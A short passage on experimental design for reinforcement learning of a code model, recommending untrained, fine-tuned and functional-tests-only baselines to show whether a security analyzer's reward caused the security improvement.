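The untrained model is the baseline for the whole training procedure. If the model was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned version needs the same tests, because only the difference between that version and the final one can come from the reward. It is also useful to compare the final model with one trained for the same number of steps with functional tests as the only reward. If that model becomes just as secure, the analyzer's verdicts did not cause the improvement.
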